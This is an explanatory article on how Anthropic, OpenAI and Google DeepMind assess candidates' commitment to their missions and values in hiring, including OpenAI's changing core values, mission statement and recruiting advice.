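# Mission and values interviews in frontier AI lab hiring

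## What labs mean by mission and values interviews

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tell job applicants to prepare to talk about the company's mission as well as their own skills. In its *Interview guide*, OpenAI asks for people "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI" and recommends reading its Charter, a 2018 statement of the principles by which it would pursue AGI. Google DeepMind advises applicants to think about how its mission "resonates with you personally". Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that interviewers will ask technical candidates what motivates them and other candidates what draws them to the work.

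OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research arm and makes the Gemini models. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Each lab words the definition differently, and OpenAI uses the term in its interview guide without defining it.

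A mission interview is any part of hiring in which someone judges a candidate's commitment to the lab's stated purpose. It can be a whole session, like Anthropic's non-technical culture interview on values and motives, or a single question in a recruiter's phone call. Interviewers usually also judge how well the candidate fits the company's core values, the short list of qualities it publishes for staff and applicants. Some of Anthropic's seven values concern the dangers of AI, while others, such as "Do the simple thing that works", would suit almost any engineering firm.

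### Where motives come up

The three labs hire in much the same stages: an application, a call with a recruiter or hiring manager, skills tests, final interviews and a decision. Candidates' motives can count from the start. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a question from Anthropic's application form that February: "Why do you want to work at Anthropic?" In a note beside it, the company told applicants that it valued the response highly and that great answers often ran to 200–400 words. At Google DeepMind, an employee who refers a friend must be able to vouch for the friend's work and "alignment to our mission and values", so an employee may have judged a candidate's commitment before the first interview.

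OpenAI tells candidates to be ready to discuss their "motivations and goals" in the introductory call. Its final interviews take four to six hours with four to six people. The company says they focus on the candidate's area of expertise and also assess communication and collaboration, and it mentions no separate interview on values. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, reported for the news site Axios that every Anthropic candidate has a values interview with an employee nominated to conduct it.

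OpenAI's recruiters may ask for references at the decision stage, and a former manager can discuss a candidate's motives as easily as their code. People still make the judgement, at least officially. Anthropic writes in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* that it uses Claude to develop interview questions but does not let it make hiring decisions.

An interviewer's formal score for commitment is different from an impression of commitment that affects another score. For example, a hiring manager who hears an unenthusiastic answer to "why us?" may mark the candidate down for communication without recording that the mission had anything to do with it.

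### One phrase, three beliefs

Recruiters call the quality they are looking for "mission alignment". (The phrase has nothing to do with aligning AI systems, which is the technical problem of making AI do what people intend.) In the announcement for OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier*, an online event with its recruiters, the company promised advice on "demonstrating alignment with OpenAI's mission". But a candidate could demonstrate at least three different things under that heading:

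- concern about AI safety, the conviction that AI could do serious harm and that preventing the harm matters;
- belief that AGI is achievable, and near;
- acceptance of this particular company's charter, values and strategy.

OpenAI's phrase "collaboratively building safe AGI" includes all three, but someone could hold any one of them without the others, as a few hypothetical candidates show.

An engineer might care about AI safety because she spent four years on software that sorts hospital patients by urgency and found that the model ranked older patients too low. She might also think AGI is forty years off, if it comes at all. A researcher might expect AGI within three years, find most talk of danger overwrought, and want to be there when it arrives. An economist might share the researcher's forecast and the engineer's worry, and conclude that no company should be building AGI. A payroll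 manager might have no opinion on any of this, yet sincerely accept a lab's published values and work hard there for ten years.

The economist has real counterparts. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also talks about catastrophic risk but draws the opposite conclusion. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* that Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that the company would stop if it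 came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So a candidate can fully share Anthropic's fears and still reject its plan. Coxon presumably passed Anthropic's interviews, but an interviewer sees a candidate's commitment on only one day, and both the person and the company can change afterwards.

It is harder to tell from the labs' public pages whether any of them screens for belief in AGI. Of the three companies' guides to their hiring process, only OpenAI's uses the term. Anthropic's careers page refers to "powerful AI", and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This is mild evidence against a formal test of belief in AGI at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but it is not evidence about what individual interviewers ask.

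A values interview can also test for this belief indirectly. Anthropic's values refer to unprecedented risks and benefits, and include guiding the world through a technological revolution that could "change the course of human history". The hospital engineer would have trouble agreeing to that without changing her mind about how far AI will go. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that candidates who talk only about surface-level risks in products rarely get through the culture interview, because Anthropic's interviewers care about more fundamental questions. If that is right, she could fail a test of concern about safety even though she cares a great deal about it.

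These distinctions probably mattered less when the labs were small. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan writes, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Recruiters could largely take concern and belief in powerful AI for granted. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and recruiters can't assume that an accountant or a sales manager has either.

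### Questions about the past and about the imaginary

The two standard ways to assess a candidate's values in an interview are behavioural questions, about what the candidate did in a real situation, and hypothetical questions, about what the candidate would do or feel in an imagined one. According to Mills, Anthropic's interviewers use both. They ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant also recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero.

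Google DeepMind recommends structuring answers with the STAR method (situation, task, action, result), which fits behavioural questions best. The hospital engineer might explain that her employer wanted to ship the patient-sorting model before anyone had tested it on people over eighty (situation), that the release needed her signature (task), that she withheld it and ran the tests herself (action), and that the company shipped a corrected model a month late (result). An interviewer can ask about every part of this, including who objected and how the delay affected her, and a former colleague could confirm or contradict the story. A new graduate may never have had the power to delay anything, and so may have less to tell, whatever their values.

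A new graduate can answer a hypothetical question as easily as a veteran. But candidates don't give up any stock by answering, and they can often guess the preferred reply. Psychologists who study hiring have tested how well each kind of answer predicts behaviour at work.

Neither question tests all three beliefs. A candidate could describe a moral dilemma very well without having thought about AI. The share-price question mainly tests whether the candidate accepts the company's order of priorities, and someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy could still answer it well.

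The labs most openly advertise a third type of question, which asks for the candidate's motive. OpenAI (2025) tells applicants to be prepared to answer "Why OpenAI?", in advice drawn from a talk by its head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Anthropic's application form included the question "Why Anthropic?" Candidates can rehearse an answer to this question more easily than to anything else in the process. It is more informative when the interviewer follows it with a behavioural question, such as what the candidate has already done about the problem they say they care about.

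### How far to trust the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these interviews comes from, in rough order of reliability, the companies' own pages, recruiters and executives speaking on record, news reports that rely on anonymous sources, anonymous posts by candidates, and guides from coaching firms. A company's page is the best authority on official policy, but a reporter who has talked to several former employees may know more about what happens in the interviews.

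Company pages show what a lab formally asks for, but not whether interviewers follow the policy. If a page doesn't mention a practice, that is only weak evidence that the lab doesn't use it. Anthropic's careers page describes its interviews without mentioning a culture interview, but Daniela Amodei, its co-founder and president, has said in a video Mills quotes that the company has had one "since day one".

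That remark belongs to the on-record category, in which a named insider stands behind the claim. These insiders know the process, but they are also trying to attract applicants. When OpenAI's recruiting team writes that "alignment with our mission is what drives us", that is reliable evidence of what the company wants applicants to hear, but weaker evidence of how much alignment can make up for a mediocre coding test.

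A handful of anonymous sources can establish that a question exists, but not how often interviewers ask it or how they weigh the answer. One applicant told Mills about being asked a question about the stock going to zero. A former employee said that interviewers get suggested questions rather than a full script, which would explain why other applicants remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. The sources also disagree about when interviewers started asking about the stock. Two former employees told Mills that the question was not previously part of the process, but posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, indicate that candidates were already getting it in 2025.

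Mills also quotes a Blind user who admitted to an interviewer that they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and who thought the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The post, if genuine, is one person's memory of one conversation, and it can't show that the answer led to a rejection. Anthropic gives candidates no feedback on interviews, so even an honest applicant who failed would be guessing at the reason.

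Coaching firms are the weakest source, mainly because they earn money when interviews look intimidating. In *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, written for the coaching firm IGotAnOffer, Pelaez calls the interview one of the hardest stages in Anthropic's hiring and says every candidate has one, whatever the role. These guides do get some things right, and the second claim agrees with Mills's reporting. Exponent's *Anthropic culture guide* plausibly describes interviewers who promise that there is no right or wrong answer and then spend several minutes probing a single reply.

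Other details have no visible support. Interview Query's *OpenAI Interview Questions & Process Guide (2025)* describes a hiring committee at OpenAI that weighs feedback against a "hiring rubric". Testlify, whose guide offers to help employers copy OpenAI's process, claims that most OpenAI interview processes end with a "culture, or founder, loop". OpenAI mentions neither in its own guide. Both could still exist, given what Anthropic leaves off its careers page, but readers can't check. A respectable host doesn't make a guide more reliable. Harvard career services' *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025) looks like university advice, but it promotes a 62-page interview guide from the coaching firm Rora.

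None of the three labs gives a scoring rubric or pass rates for mission questions in its public guidance to applicants. Google DeepMind comes closest, promising to assess everyone on "clearly defined criteria", but it does not publish the criteria. Keeping them private is understandable, since candidates would rehearse to them. Pass rates would be safer to release, and Anthropic has shown some willingness to publish research on its own hiring. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions and that its managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Their key findings do not cover how many candidates fail over values. Dario Amodei has said that the company turned away many very talented people who lacked other qualities it wanted, according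 to *टैलेंट के बावजूद नौकरी नहीं* (2026), a Hindi report by the Indian business site Moneycontrol, but this does not show what share of candidates was rejected.

The Interview Guys, a careers blog, reports that most Anthropic candidates fail the values round. It attributes the claim to Anthropic recruiters "quoted in third-party prep guides", so one guide is citing others. Even an accurate figure would need to be compared with failure rates in other rounds. If most candidates also fail the coding rounds, a majority failing the values round would show only that Anthropic is hard to get into.

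## OpenAI's 2023 change of core values to "AGI focus"

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI replaced all six core values on its careers page with five new ones and put "AGI focus" first. AGI had been OpenAI's official purpose since at least April 2018, when it published its Charter, so it isn't obvious how much the new list added. Several news sites nevertheless reported it as a change of direction.

### The Charter before 2023

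OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without thinking the way people do, as long as it did most jobs better. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the company would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. The Charter gives no date for AGI and calls the timeline uncertain, so someone could accept all of it and still think AGI was decades away.

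Some of the commitments could seriously hurt the company's business. OpenAI writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, and company directors normally owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It doesn't say who would estimate those odds or decide whether a rival was safety-conscious. Still, an engineer who took the promise seriously had to accept that she might one day stop working on her own company's model and help a competitor build theirs.

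OpenAI also argues in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". People who worry about AI disagree about this, and a candidate who thinks that no company should be building AGI would have to reject it.

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), a profile in MIT Technology Review, reports that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a fun way to bond. Half the lab bet on it arriving within 15 years, and the other half presumably expected it later or not at all. This is decent evidence that OpenAI had not required employees to expect AGI soon when it hired them.

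Hao also reported that commitment affected pay, describing the Charter as "so sacred that employees' pay is tied to how well they adhere to it" (quoted in The Next Web, 2020). If so, managers were already judging employees' commitment three years before "AGI focus" appeared. But adhering to the Charter involves conduct as much as belief. A researcher could adhere to it by reporting a conflict of interest, or by holding back a release that worried her, and still vote for 2060 in the annual poll.

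Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews for the profile, some with current and former employees. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one commenter agreed with the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati that the profile had the tone of a hit piece "but without an actual hit". Another thought the tone was more accusing than the content but found the main criticisms fair. Nobody in the discussion disputed the claim about pay.

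### Six values become five

By October 2022, OpenAI's careers page listed the old values and introduced them with the statement that the company's mission was to build safe AGI (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI then edited the page at least twice. The fourth value was "Pragmatic & Impact-Driven" in January 2023 and had become "Impact-driven" by March (OpenAI, *Join us in shaping the future of technology*, 2023). The new introductions at the top of the page referred to safe and beneficial AI but not AGI, less than a year before OpenAI made "AGI focus" its first value.

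The news site Semafor reported the new list on 12 October 2023. An Internet Archive capture from 25 September still shows the old one, so OpenAI made the change within those 17 days. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’* (2023) gives a slightly wider window, from 25 September to 16 October.

The old values were, in order, Audacious, Thoughtful, Unpretentious, Impact-driven, Collaborative, and Growth-oriented. The new ones were AGI focus, Intense and scrappy, Scale, Make something people love, and Team spirit. The table pairs each old value with the closest new value. OpenAI did not publish these pairings, and some match only loosely.

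| Old value, as worded in March 2023 | Nearest new value, October 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| No equivalent | **AGI focus.** The aim is safe and beneficial AGI with "a massive positive impact on humanity's future". Work that doesn't serve this aim is "out of scope". |
| **Unpretentious.** Staff don't mind "boring work" and are "not motivated to prove we have the best ideas". | **Intense and scrappy.** Exceptional results take urgency and hard work, "often on unglamorous stuff". "Be unpretentious and do what works; find the best ideas wherever they come from." |
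| **Audacious.** "We make bold bets and aren't afraid to go against established norms." | **Scale.** Scale "is magic", in models, systems, people, processes and ambitions. "When in doubt, scale it up." |
| **Impact-driven.** OpenAI is "a company of builders who care deeply about real-world implications and applications". | **Make something people love.** Technology and products should have "a transformatively positive effect on people's lives". |
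| **Collaborative.** "Our biggest advances grow from work done across multiple teams." | **Team spirit.** The biggest advances "come from effective collaboration in and across teams", whose goals must stay "perfectly aligned". "Nothing is someone else's problem." |
| **Thoughtful.** "We thoroughly consider the consequences of our work and welcome diversity of thought." | No clear equivalent |
| **Growth-oriented.** "We believe in the power of feedback", and in continuous learning. | No clear equivalent |

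Much of the old list survived under new headings. OpenAI kept the word "unpretentious" and barely changed the sentence about collaboration. TechRound, a British business site, also observed that the earlier principles seemed to remain in the new ones, though less explicitly.

The most important value OpenAI dropped was "Thoughtful." The word "safe" in "AGI focus" partly covers it, since a company can't build safe AGI without considering consequences. But under "Thoughtful," OpenAI had also welcomed diversity of thought, and in the new list it asked for teams with perfectly aligned goals. These aren't strictly contradictory, since people can share a goal and disagree about methods. Still, a candidate who doubted the goal itself would have found the old list easier to accept.

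The change also made the list harder to use in an interview. All six old values were adjectives that could describe a person, so an interviewer could ask for a time when the candidate was collaborative or unpretentious. "Intense and scrappy" still works that way, but "AGI focus" and "Scale" describe what the company is trying to do and how. Most people applying in 2023 had never worked on anything they would have called AGI, so an interviewer assessing AGI focus would have had little past behaviour to ask about and would have had to ask for their opinions instead.

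### What critics made of it

OpenAI did not explain the new list in any of the coverage. It did not immediately respond to Semafor's request for comment. The Independent asked whether the change signalled a shift in the company's direction but printed no reply.

The Independent's headline described the change as a move from "thoughtful" to "scrappy". In *The Ever-So-Ethical OpenAI Just Replaced Its “Core Values” With Completely Different Ones*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai asked whether values that a company can replace so easily were ever core. The question is fair, but "completely different" overstates the change, since much of the old wording remained. OpenAI had always organised itself around AGI, and it might have decided that its old list was too generic, because any software firm could have called itself audacious and collaborative.

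Al-Sibai's other complaint, that OpenAI had put AGI first without settling what AGI was, is harder to answer. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". By September, in an interview with New York Magazine, he was comparing it to a median human whom you could hire as a co-worker. An AI that could do the work of an average bookkeeper, paralegal or programmer would meet the later description but fall well short of the earlier one. The Charter has a third definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most valuable work.

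OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, contained another definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a provision that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to a 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes, the companies had agreed that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The clause appears to have ended in April 2026, when they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technological progress.

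The definition of AGI matters for hiring because it determines how much the value excludes when everything else is "out of scope". One interviewer scoring a candidate on AGI focus might want someone who expects machines to surpass every scientist, while another might want someone who is keen to automate office work.

### From "AGI focus" to "Feel the AGI"

By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the 2023 list on its careers page with four values (Humanity first, Act with humility, Feel the AGI and Ship joy) and four operating principles. OpenAI seems to have made this change quietly as well. The best evidence for its date is a test version of a careers page from an unrelated company, Recommend, which had pasted in OpenAI's text and left in the words "Working at OpenAI means". Recommend's *Shape how productivity and creativity merge with AI* was online by 18 July 2025, so OpenAI must have written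 the newer list between October 2023 and that day.

Recommend's copy has three of the operating principles: Find a way, Creativity over control, and Update quickly. OpenAI may have added the fourth later, or Recommend may have left it out. (It did add a line of its own, "Test adding new paragraph".)

Coaching firms were slower to notice. In August 2025, the University of Miami's careers site reposted Exponent's *Get a Job at OpenAI*, which tells candidates to make sure their answers in the recruiter's call reflect OpenAI's core values. It then lists the five values from 2023, though OpenAI had already written a replacement list.

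AGI drops from first place to third in the newer list, but the value is more demanding. A person can focus on AGI as a goal while doubting that anyone will reach it, whereas "Feel the AGI" calls for conviction. OpenAI explains the value by stating that AGI "will be powerful in an unprecedented way, with potential for upside and downside", and that building it takes "a deep sense of responsibility". The first statement is a prediction that a sceptic would have trouble endorsing. "Act with humility", which means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and staying open to being wrong, is in tension with that conviction. It also restores some of what OpenAI lost when it dropped "Thoughtful".

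"Feeling the AGI" began as slang among OpenAI staff, popularised by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was the company's chief scientist until 2024. *Joining OpenAI at 10*, a December 2025 essay by Simo, the executive who runs the company's product side, reports that people there often use the phrase. Simo connects it to a deep belief that AGI is possible, and that it is worth building because intelligence has driven every major leap in human progress. This covers two of the things recruiters can mean by mission alignment, belief in AGI and acceptance of the company's plan to build it, but doesn't include a date for AGI's arrival.

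Judging by Simo's essay, OpenAI's rule that everything should serve AGI probably doesn't exclude many projects, or many of the people who would work on them. Simo writes that products are steps on the way to AGI, and that employees often debate whether even a very successful product would be a distraction. But the essay's examples of research that turned into products include a shopping tool and Sora, a video app that grew out of an attempt to understand physics. If a shopping tool can count as progress towards AGI, it's hard to think of a popular product that couldn't. The rule may still affect how employees argue for their projects.

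### New wording for the mission

OpenAI has also rewritten its mission statement several times. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the statements in the nine tax returns OpenAI filed as a non-profit, and prints six versions. In the earliest, OpenAI's goal was "to advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. From 2021, the goal was to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence". In the return for 2024, released in November 2025, the mission became simply to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

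Every earlier version of the mission included the word "safe" or "safely", but the last has neither. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the omission, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. OpenAI had already addressed the rewording when it announced its restructuring into a for-profit company, writing that the words had changed "to serve the same goal" and that it had planned to achieve the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

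A job applicant would have noticed little difference, though Ebrahim may be right about the boards. The 2024 wording is almost exactly the mission sentence that had been in OpenAI's Charter since 2018, but in the Charter a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" comes straight after it.

The larger break came on 26 April 2026 with *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Its five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They mostly concern who gets to use AI and who benefits from it. Business Insider, as reported by the Korean news site Digital Today, counted 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new document, which is more than twice as long. The German site heise online also saw a shift from the long-term risks of AGI towards economics and power.

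A word count is a crude measure, though, because one of the two remaining mentions is the mission itself, and Altman also writes about "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points to a possible reason for the new vocabulary. On his personal blog that month, Altman had compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. This view suggests that he still takes AGI very seriously.

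More significantly, Altman does not repeat the commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. The closest he comes is to say he expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, which a company could do while still competing. He does promise to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", which would be an improvement on October 2023. But he doesn't explain why the commitment to stop competing is gone, beyond remarking that OpenAI is a much larger force in the world than it was.

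Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may well be true in practice, but OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the Charter, and its interview guide still recommended the Charter to candidates in July 2026. An applicant who followed the guide that summer might have sincerely praised OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival, even though the chief executive had left that promise out of the company's principles three months earlier.

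### Did the list change who was hired?

A new list of values could lead recruiters to rewrite job adverts and interviewers to change their questions or the way they score answers. It could also deter people who think AGI is a fantasy from applying once they see the careers page. To find out whether any of this happened in 2023, one would need to know what applicants and new employees believed before and after the change.

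A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that in the spring of 2023 OpenAI received applications from 1,000 people who expected AGI within ten years and 1,000 equally skilled sceptics, and hired 20 of the believers and 10 of the sceptics. Believers were already twice as likely to be hired. If the figures were the same a year later, the list had no effect on hiring, although OpenAI still favoured believers. If OpenAI instead hired 20 believers and five sceptics from equally large groups, interviewers had probably become stricter. But if only 300 sceptics applied and OpenAI hired three, each still had a 1% chance of being hired, and the change had happened before the interviews. The last two cases both result in fewer sceptics being hired, so someone who looked only at the new employees couldn't tell which had happened.

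Even with those figures, the list would not be the only possible explanation. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and The Independent noted that some experts had brought forward their forecasts for AGI since then. Applicants everywhere were probably becoming more inclined to believe in it. A comparison with Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the same months could help account for this. If sceptics became rarer among new employees at all three labs, OpenAI's careers page is unlikely to be the reason.

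Growth and departures make it hard to infer anything from the beliefs of OpenAI's current staff. The company had roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for The Information (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026). As at Anthropic, growth brings in accountants and salespeople who may care less about AGI than researchers do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months (Fortune, 2024). If a survey found less concern about safety at OpenAI in late 2024 than in early 2023, those departures could explain the difference even if hiring had not changed.

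OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any figures on applicants' beliefs, or its interview questions from before and after October 2023. The available evidence suggests that the new list of values mostly put an existing preference into writing. The most direct evidence is Steven Levy's Wired profile of the company (republished by CyberEd), which came out in September 2023, just before the new values appeared. OpenAI executives told Levy that they doubted someone who didn't believe in AGI would fit in, and the assumption was that employees had already selected themselves. This is consistent with Hao's earlier finding about the annual vote, since a person can be sure that AGI is coming and still not expect it until 2045.

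Exponent's guide is some evidence that the list affected what candidates prepared to say. It also claims that OpenAI's behavioural interview evaluates "your belief in the mission". But only two of the six behavioural questions it attributes to real candidates concern the company. One is why the candidate wants to work at OpenAI, and the other is which parts of its mission statement resonate. Neither mentions AGI, and an interviewer could have asked both in 2022. The interview guide's phrase about "building safe AGI" may not come from the 2023 list either, because OpenAI was already using nearly the same words on its careers page in October 2022.

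If OpenAI still holds the annual vote that Hao described, it could run a rough test by comparing the first-vote forecasts of people who joined in the few months before October 2023 with those of people who joined in the few months after. Opinion outside the company would have had little time to change between the two groups. The test would need to exclude people who joined straight after the change, since many of them would have interviewed under the old list.

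## How OpenAI interviews for commitment to its mission

OpenAI's interviewers ask candidates why they want to work there, and some ask for opinions on AI safety. But there seems to be no public account of the company rejecting anyone for doubting that AGI is coming. In its interview guide, OpenAI lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the things it cares about, along with collaboration, effective communication and openness to feedback. It doesn't explain how much each counts.

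### From application to offer

OpenAI's recruiters typically take a week to review an application. If there seems to be a fit, the candidate has the introductory call about motivations and goals, then takes the skills tests. Depending on the team, these could be coding with an interviewer, a take-home project or a technical test, and some candidates do more than one. Those who pass have four to six hours of final interviews over one or two days. OpenAI holds these by video unless the candidate prefers to visit its San Francisco office, and it tells candidates to expect an answer within a week.

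OpenAI tells engineering candidates that it looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, optimal performance and good test coverage in final interviews. It gives no similarly specific criteria for commitment to its mission. One interviewer could judge a candidate's passion for building safe AGI by how well they know the Charter, and another by how excited they sound.

OpenAI also describes its mission in two ways in the guide. In the section on hiring philosophy the goal is "safe AGI", but a little later OpenAI writes that all its employees share a dedication to building "safe artificial intelligence that benefits all of humanity". The hospital engineer, who doubts that AGI is close, could readily accept the second version but might hesitate over the first.

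Candidates probably get time to talk about values even without a separate interview on them. The guide from Harvard career services describes a behavioural interview with the team lead, made up mostly of "tell me about a time when" questions. It advises candidates to know the company's mission and expect "big-picture" questions. It also warns that the coding questions are very hard and that "you really need to be a coding machine", so knowing the Charter well presumably won't make up for weak programming.

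The details seem to vary, or the coaching firms have some of them wrong. Exponent describes a final stage of three to six interviews of about 30 minutes each, or about three hours at most, which is well short of what OpenAI tells candidates to expect.

### What the head of recruiting looked for

OpenAI published a talk in July 2025 in which Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then its head of recruiting, told an online audience of about 11,000 what the company wants from candidates. Candela had been in the job for five weeks. Before that, he had led the team that tests OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks, then spent three months as an intern writing code for the health team. Much of his advice came from the company's recruiters, who had prepared about ten pages of notes for him.

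Candela grouped people's reasons for joining OpenAI into four categories. The first was the mission, which he described as building AGI and bringing it to humanity responsibly. The others were a culture in which people act without waiting for permission, cutting-edge research backed by enormous computing power, and the quality of the colleagues. He didn't say how many people gave each reason. The last three could easily attract an engineer with no opinion about AGI.

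The host, Natalie Cone, who manages OpenAI's online forum, asked Candela why alignment with the mission and culture was so important. Candela replied that OpenAI was building technology that would change the world, and that nobody had a blueprint for building it or releasing it responsibly. Employees therefore have to adapt quickly and decide a lot for themselves. He thought only culture, which he defined as "what people do when you're not looking", could hold together a large team working this way. He also recalled an AI conference where someone asked the cellist Yo-Yo Ma what it would take to trust a powerful AI. Ma said he would need to know who had built it and what their intentions and values were.

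This is a good argument for hiring people with sound values and judgment, but a weaker one for hiring people who agree with OpenAI. An economist who thinks no company should be building AGI might have the intentions Ma hoped for. The argument also doesn't depend on AGI being near, because an employee who decides alone whether to release a flawed medical tool can do harm even if machines never outperform scientists.

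Candela then listed what OpenAI looks for, in no particular order: ownership of problems from start to finish, a builder's mentality, curiosity, motivation, a record of excellence, low ego and teamwork. The list did not include belief in AGI. The closest item was motivation, which Candela explained with the question "why do you want to come here". He added that AI expertise mattered less, since OpenAI's residency programme had taken researchers from physics and biochemistry. (Cone mentioned a professional poker player.) Later, when an audience member asked about talent in a "post-AGI world", Candela noted that people still debate what reaching AGI would mean, a question a recruiter would have to settle before testing candidates for belief in it.

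He also said that after his own interviews, a recruiter told him people had appreciated his humility, because he was willing to take a role probably many levels below others he could have had. That willingness is better evidence of commitment than a speech about the mission, since he was giving something up. It isn't conclusive, though, because someone who expected OpenAI's shares to rise sharply might also accept a junior title.

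On Cone's first day, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba took her for coffee and asked why she had wanted to join. She had little technical background and had worked for years in restaurants. She wanted to join because she thought an outsider would take less for granted when building a community to help with the technology. Her reason had nothing to do with when AGI would arrive. OpenAI had already hired her by then, so her answer could not have affected that decision.

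### How to answer "Why OpenAI?"

Candela gave no model answer, but he advised candidates to work out how their past work "intersects with our mission" and to use their own questions to learn about the culture, the mission and the company's challenges. He also advised them to leave questions about pay, level and location for later, and not to lead with their job titles.

The hospital engineer could follow all of this honestly. She could connect her past to the mission, without forecasting anything, by saying that she once caught a model ranking older patients too low and wants to find similar faults in ChatGPT's medical answers before millions of people rely on them. OpenAI's health team does work of this kind, and Candela's internship included designing tests of how well models respond to health questions.

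The advice about pay is sensible, but it makes interviews a slightly worse measure of commitment. Candela said he respected people's concern for their careers and objected only to the timing. Two candidates could care equally about money, but the one who has heard the talk will keep quiet about salary until the offer, while the other may bring it up in the first ten minutes.

Three days after publishing the talk, OpenAI published an advice sheet, *How to Stand Out to OpenAI Recruiters*, which gives the mission more prominence than Candela did. In the first lines, OpenAI asks for people who are "inspired by this mission", meaning safe AGI that benefits all of humanity, and soon after tells candidates to prepare for "Why OpenAI?". Someone who thinks AGI is impossible would be unlikely to find the attempt to build it inspiring. But the qualities OpenAI wants candidates to demonstrate are ownership,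 agency, building things and curiosity, including curiosity about "the ethical implications of their work". The section headed "Answer the 'Why?'" is about explaining the reasons behind one's past work.

The sheet's key qualities don't include low ego and teamwork, which Candela had called extremely close to his heart. The differences probably come from hurried editing more than from disagreement. But they suggest that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI's recruiters had no single fixed list of the qualities they wanted, or at least weren't showing one to candidates.

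Two of those recruiters, Sarah Warkov and Red Avila, held the follow-up session in September. OpenAI's announcement listed showing alignment with its mission alongside writing a clear résumé and preparing for coding interviews. That treats alignment as something a candidate can learn to present better, which is realistic but awkward for an interviewer who wants to know how committed the candidate is. The schedule allowed half an hour for these topics and stories about how OpenAI had hired some of its most accomplished researchers, and another 25 minutes for questions.

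### Believers in the early years

OpenAI's founders hardly needed to ask candidates whether they believed in AGI, because few people who didn't would have wanted to join. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder*, reports Altman's recollection that people in 2014 were "afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI project. Altman also said pursuing AGI was "cancelable" at the time, meaning it could ruin a career. If he is right, agreeing to join was decent evidence of commitment.

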